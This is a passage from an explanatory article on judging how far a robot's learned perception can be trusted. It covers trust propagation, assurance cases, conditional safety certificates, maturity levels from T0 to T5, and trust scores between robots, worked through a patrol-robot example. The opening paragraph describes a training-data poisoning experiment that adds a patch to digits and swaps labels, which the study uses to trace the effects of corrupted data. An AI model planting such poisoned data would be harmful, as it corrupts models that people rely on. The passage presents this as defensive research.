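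In another experiment, the researchers put a small patch on a third of the training digits and swapped the labels for 6 and 9. PaTAS gave a trust value of 0.90 for the digit 3 and 0.58 for the digit 6. This difference is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers had told the system which pixels and labels to distrust. In later tests, they estimated the opinions on the inputs from data and found that those opinions, not passing trust through the network, made it possible to detect unfamiliar and corrupted inputs. PaTAS seems useful for tracing the effects of bad training data, but a robot's owner couldn't use its values to set a speed limit.

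Subjective logic more naturally suits vehicles that receive data from elsewhere. *A Subjective-Logic-based Reliability Estimation Mechanism for Cooperative Information* (2019) describes how a car can combine the results of four tests of a roadside unit's data into one reliability estimate. More recently, according to CORDIS, the EU's research portal, the EU project CONNECT built a trust framework for connected vehicles, using subjective logic and evidence gathered during operation.

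The car and telecoms industry group 5GAA defines two separate quantities in *A Framework for Dynamic Trustworthiness Assessment in Cooperative and Automated Vehicles* (2025). The Actual Trustworthiness Level reflects how far the available evidence supports trusting the data, and the Required Trustworthiness Level reflects how much trust the task needs. Separating them avoids a fault in DiLuoffo's formula, which raised the detector's own score when the stakes were higher.

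### Arguments built on evidence

An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptable for a stated use. It starts with a claim, divides it into smaller claims, and continues until evidence can support each one directly. For the patrol robot, the main claim might be that it stops in time for at least 97% of people who enter its path in clear weather. The claims beneath it might be:

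- The detector reports at least 97% of people in time to brake (counted encounters).
- The robot stops within half a metre of a braking command (brake tests).
- The robot stays parked when visibility is poor (tests of the visibility sensor).

John Rushby of SRI International argues that assessors should weigh evidence about the real system at the bottom of such a tree and check only the logic further up. Each logical step should be simple enough that the claim must be true if the claims beneath it are. In the example, it is easy to see that a step is missing, because nothing in the list shows that the braking command promptly follows a detection.

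An assurance case can hold very different kinds of evidence without converting them to a common scale. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* distinguishes four, each with its own limits:

| Kind of evidence | Example for the patrol robot | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Formal | A certified radius | The mathematical model may not match reality |
| Statistical | An upper bound on the miss rate | The sample may not match actual use |
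| Empirical | Results in simulated fog | The tests cover only some situations |
| Operational | A year's log of near misses | The robot may not have met the dangerous cases |

The survey therefore recommends combining the evidence through explicit claims and assumptions instead of adding different kinds of results into a single score. Double counting can still happen in an assurance case, but it is easier to notice because a reader can see that two claims rest on the same 1,000 recordings.

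Rushby also explains how such an argument can strengthen the results of trials. Suppose the argument gives 90% confidence that a system has no faults, and the system then runs for m hours without failure. He concludes that we can be reasonably confident of another 10 × m hours without failure. The chance of this is about 93%, even if we assume the most unfavourable failure rate for a faulty system. Without the argument, he says, we can barely expect another m hours.

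This works well for conventional aircraft software, but nobody could claim 90% confidence that the patrol robot's detector has no faults, because it is known to miss people. Rushby accepts that autonomous systems will not have a failure-free record and that confidence in their design will be lower. The owner can still use prior beliefs to argue for a low miss rate, as in the earlier calculations, but the benefit is smaller.

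### Promises that depend on conditions

Most assurance cases are documents for people to read, but a conditional safety certificate puts part of the argument into a form the robot can use while it works. The certificate lists several levels of service for a component and the conditions under which the component's engineers guarantee each level. The robot checks these conditions and applies the best level whose conditions all hold.

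For the patrol robot's detector, the engineers could reuse the upper bounds on the miss rate from the earlier tests:

| Conditions that the robot checks | Guaranteed miss rate | What the robot may do |
|---|---|---|
| Clear weather, clean lens, images less than 0.1 seconds old | At most 3% | Patrol at 1.4 metres per second |
| Rain, clean lens, images less than 0.1 seconds old | At most 13% | Patrol at 0.7 metres per second |
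| Fog, clean lens, images less than 0.1 seconds old | At most 27% | Return to its dock at 0.3 metres per second |
| Anything else, or a condition it can't check | None | Stop and call a guard |

Halving the speed from 1.4 to 0.7 metres per second cuts the braking distance from about 50 centimetres to 12. The braking system would have its own certificate, which might require dry brakes and a charged battery. The robot may drive at full speed only if the certificates for both parts allow it, so a problem in either part limits the whole robot, and there is no need to multiply scores.

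Engineers do the hard reasoning before deployment, so the robot only has to check conditions, which it can do many times a second. But the certificate has the same blind spots as an uncertainty wrapper. For example, a scene with a man carrying plasterboard on a clear day meets every condition in the top row. The checks can also fail, as they did in the Tesla crashes.

*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* describes a similar check called runtime admission. Before a task, software checks the robot's configuration and health, the surroundings, the permissions, the available safeguards and whether the evidence still applies. It can then allow, restrict or refuse the task, or refer the decision to a person. For example, a robot whose evidence covers only an empty workspace might have to slow down when someone comes near.

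### Checking the robot's picture of the world

An assurance case would be easier to write if only part of the robot involved a learned component. *Model-Centered Assurance For Autonomous Systems* (Jha, Rushby and Shankar, 2020) proposes dividing the argument in two. Perception builds a model of the world, such as a map of nearby people and cars with their positions and speeds, and other software uses it to plan actions. The first part of the argument is that a plan is safe if the model is accurate, which conventional software can check, as in the doer/checker designs described earlier. The second part, which is harder to show, is that the model is good enough.

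Jha and colleagues consider the robot's model of the world good enough if every action that looks safe in the model is also safe in the world. The reverse need not be true. If the model shows an obstacle where there is only a shadow, the robot makes a needless detour, but if the model leaves out a person, the robot may hit them.

A robot usually builds its model from sensor readings. Jha and colleagues reverse this process: the robot uses its model to predict the next readings, then measures how far the actual readings differ from the prediction. A small difference leads to a small update, while a large one is a "surprise", which can mean a sensor or software error, a wrong model, or a change in the world.

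The robot then has to work out the cause. If one camera briefly disagrees with everything else, the robot can ignore it for a few frames. If the sun is dazzling the cameras, a car can move into the shade of a truck. If many sensors disagree with the model, the robot should correct or rebuild the model. General knowledge can also help. If a camera detects a bicycle on a motorway where bicycles are banned, the bicycle may be a picture on the back of a van.

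This approach would help with detections that come and go. If the patrol robot's detector has reported a person for two seconds and then reports an empty path, the robot predicts that the person is still there and keeps them in its model until it has an explanation for the change. Jha and colleagues contrast this with how Uber's software handled the woman's changing labels.

It would not help with a consistent blind spot. Jha and colleagues give the example of a system that can't see red cars. Its model contains no red cars, so it predicts none, and the sensors report none. Likewise, the people the patrol robot's detector missed in every frame would have caused no surprise. To find such faults before deployment, Jha and colleagues propose a few million miles of simulated driving, in which testers compare the robot's model with the simulated world.

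They also assume that different kinds of sensor fail independently, which is plausible for random glitches but not for fog. They don't assume this for an ensemble of networks, because networks that interpret the same images may fail together.

The 2020 paper is conceptual and reports no experiments, and on his website Rushby calls his ideas for autonomous systems "highly speculative". The central requirement is hard to meet. In later work by Miao and colleagues, even cautious sets of possible states sometimes left out the true one. The approach also needs a model of the world that a checker can read, which many VLAs lack. Their developers would have to add one before anyone could apply this argument.

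### Reopening a claim

Assurance cases go out of date when the robot, the site or the software changes, and engineers mostly maintain them by hand. Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases*, propose a framework for keeping the argument current in three phases:

1. Before deployment, engineers verify the design, build the assurance case, and mark the claims that depend on later evidence. They also estimate how much it would cost to renew each piece of evidence.
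2. During operation, monitors check the assumptions behind the claims and track a confidence score for each one. If the score falls below a threshold, such as 0.95, the claim reopens for review.
3. After an update or a persistent alarm, engineers sort the affected claims into valid, invalid and uncertain. They renew the evidence in an order that depends on its cost and its importance for safety.

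If the patrol robot's detector misses several people in a row, that could be grounds to re-examine the claim that it misses at most 3% of people in clear weather. The operator could then restrict the robot to half speed during the review, rather than wait for the next annual inspection.

The case study is a hypothetical inspection robot in a nuclear storage facility. It visits four points in a fixed order, measures the radiation at each and sends the readings to a remote station. If the radiation exceeds one threshold, the robot slows down, and if it exceeds a higher one, the robot stops and waits for someone to retrieve it. It ends the mission if its battery runs low.

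Abeywickrama and colleagues modelled this behaviour in RoboChart, which checks whether the control logic meets its requirements, and in PRISM, which calculates the probabilities of different outcomes. They also wrote a program that updates the matching part of the assurance case when an engineer changes a requirement or result in PRISM. Engineers still have to link the RoboChart results by hand.

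The study covers only the phase before deployment, so it doesn't show whether the confidence scores would fall at the right moment during operation. The robot in the scenario changes its behaviour according to radiation and battery readings, not the output of a learned model. For a detector, someone would still have to decide how a near miss or a doubtful image should change the confidence in a claim. The paper mentions several published methods for this, including Bayesian networks, but all depend on numbers that people have to choose or measure.

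### Levels from T0 to T5

In July 2026, *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* proposed both a layered framework and a set of levels. It has four layers, two of which are not physical or software parts of the robot:

- The model layer interprets the surroundings and proposes actions.
- The system layer carries out those actions through sensors, computers, controllers and motors, and contains faults.
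- The evidence layer establishes what the tests and other evidence justify claiming.
- The deployment layer keeps those claims valid through monitoring, human intervention and controlled updates.

DiLuoffo's five levels describe a robot's components and where they come from. The evidence and deployment layers add what people know about the robot and how they manage it, both of which a trust score can easily leave out.

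The survey rejects a score based on the model alone because a good model can still be part of a dangerous robot. A well-calibrated model may receive data from a failing sensor, and a stable controller may accurately carry out an unsafe plan. Components that engineers have verified separately can also be unsafe together if they rest on incompatible assumptions.

The levels grade how strong a claim the evidence supports:

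| Level | What the evidence has to support |
|---|---|
| T0 | Nothing yet, however good the demonstrations look |
| T1 | Narrow, mostly predefined behaviour within independent physical limits, with a person always supervising |
| T2 | Selected skills, with monitoring and limited authority, and a person ready to take over |
| T3 | A complete task under stated conditions, including recognizing in time when to slow down, recover or ask for help |
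| T4 | Several tasks or combinations of skills in one setting, including foreseeable failures that the robot handles without immediate human help |
| T5 | A claim that people keep valid as tasks, models and conditions change |

Each level includes the requirements of the levels below it. An assessor considers capability, safety, the system's safeguards, the evidence and the management of the deployed robot. The weakest safety-critical factor limits the level the robot can reach, which is the lowest-score rule applied to grades. A robot with a very general model might therefore reach only T1 or T2, while a simple industrial robot could reach T4 in a tightly controlled workspace.

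A level applies to one use of a robot, not to the product as a whole. The patrol robot might reach T2 in clear weather if a guard can take over in time. To reach T3, it would also have to recognize fog by itself and respond before it risked hitting someone. It would be at T0 in snow, for which its owner has no evidence. The level can also fall if the evidence expires, a monitor stops working or an incident remains unexplained.

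The survey describes the levels as an analytical tool, not a certification scheme. They have no numerical thresholds, so two assessors could reasonably disagree about whether missing 3% of people is acceptable at T2. The survey leaves such limits to standards for each kind of use. According to the survey, existing standards on robot safety, functal safety and AI management cover important parts of the problem, but none covers learned models, physical contact, evaluation and maintenance together.

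The survey's safe-success rate is more immediately useful. It counts a trial as successful only if the robot completed the task without an unacceptable violation. Suppose that out of 100 patrols, the robot completes 88 safely, abandons six safely, completes five after passing too close to someone, and abandons one after a collision. The completion rate is 93%, but the safe-success rate is 88%. The survey recommends reporting all four outcomes, since the six safely abandoned patrols need a different remedy from the five close passes.

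### Scoring other robots

Some recent work uses "trust" for a score that one robot gives another. *How Physicality Enables Cy-Trust* (Gil, Yemini and colleagues, 2025) calls this score "cy-trust". A robot in a group assigns a value between 0 and 1 to data from each of the others, based on its own sensors, the situation, the network's behaviour and past experience. The value determines how much the data influence the robot's decisions.

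AlphaGalileo's *Do You Trust Me?*, a press release about this work, describes experiments in Gil's laboratory in which a group of robots tries to agree on something, such as a direction of travel, while attackers pretend to be many robots at once. The attack is a deliberate form of double counting, because one source poses as many independent ones. The cooperating robots analyse the physical radio signals to find out whether messages from apparently different senders come from the same place, and they gradually learn to ignore the fake ones.

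A similar score can be based on behaviour. In *Trust-Aware Resilient Control and Coordination of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2023), a central coordinator keeps a trust value from 0 to 1 for each vehicle and updates it based on whether the vehicle behaves as expected. Reports from other vehicles count for less if those vehicles have low trust values.

The robot's own detector still needs a score. Suppose a second patrol robot sends the message "the ramp is clear". Analysis of the radio signal can show that the message comes from a robot on the ramp, but that robot may be honest and still have missed someone. Gil, Yemini and colleagues argue in *How Physicality Enables Trust* (2023), an earlier version of the article, that confirming a machine's identity doesn't establish its trustworthiness, which also depends on the algorithms that control it. The receiving robot needs to know both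 how far to trust the message and how often the sender's detector is right in those conditions. It could combine the two with the rule for second-hand opinions.

### One number or a profile

Combining the evidence into a single number lets a buyer rank robots, an operator see a decline over a month, and software check the number against a threshold in a fraction of a millisecond. The robot also has to choose one action at a time, so some rule has to turn all the evidence into "go", "slow down" or "stop".

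A profile keeps the results separate and states the conditions for each. Suppose one robot scores 0.9 for detection, 0.9 for calibration and 0.3 for its monitor, and another scores 0.7 for all three, so both average 0.7. The robot with the weak monitor might be the better choice at a site where a guard watches its camera feed, because the guard can do part of the monitor's job. At an unattended site, the other robot may be safer. An owner who saw only the averages couldn't make this choice or know what to repair.

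The case for a single number is much stronger when the number answers a definite question and has a unit. For the patrol robot, the owner could calculate:

collisions per hour = encounters per hour × share missed × share of misses that end in a collision

If the robot encounters two people an hour and one missed encounter in 20 ends in a collision, the formula gives 0.002 collisions per hour in clear weather, where the detector misses 2% of people. The rate rises to 0.010 in rain, where the detector misses 10%, and 0.019 in fog, where it misses 19%. If the owner accepts at most 0.005 collisions per hour, the robot may patrol at full speed only in clear weather. The formula follows the sequence of events that leads to a collision, so the owner can check each measurement and recalculate if the number of visitors doubles.

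The owner still needs the profile behind the result, because the one-in-20 figure comes from a single collision among 20 missed encounters. Its 95% upper bound is about 22%, and at that rate the robot would have about 0.009 collisions per hour even in clear weather, which is above the limit. The one-in-20 figure may also be too low for fog, where people have less time to see the robot and step aside. The owner doesn't yet have enough evidence to allow full speed in any weather, and testing the detector further would do little to change that. A record of what happens after a miss would be more useful, and the owner could collect it with a test dummy.
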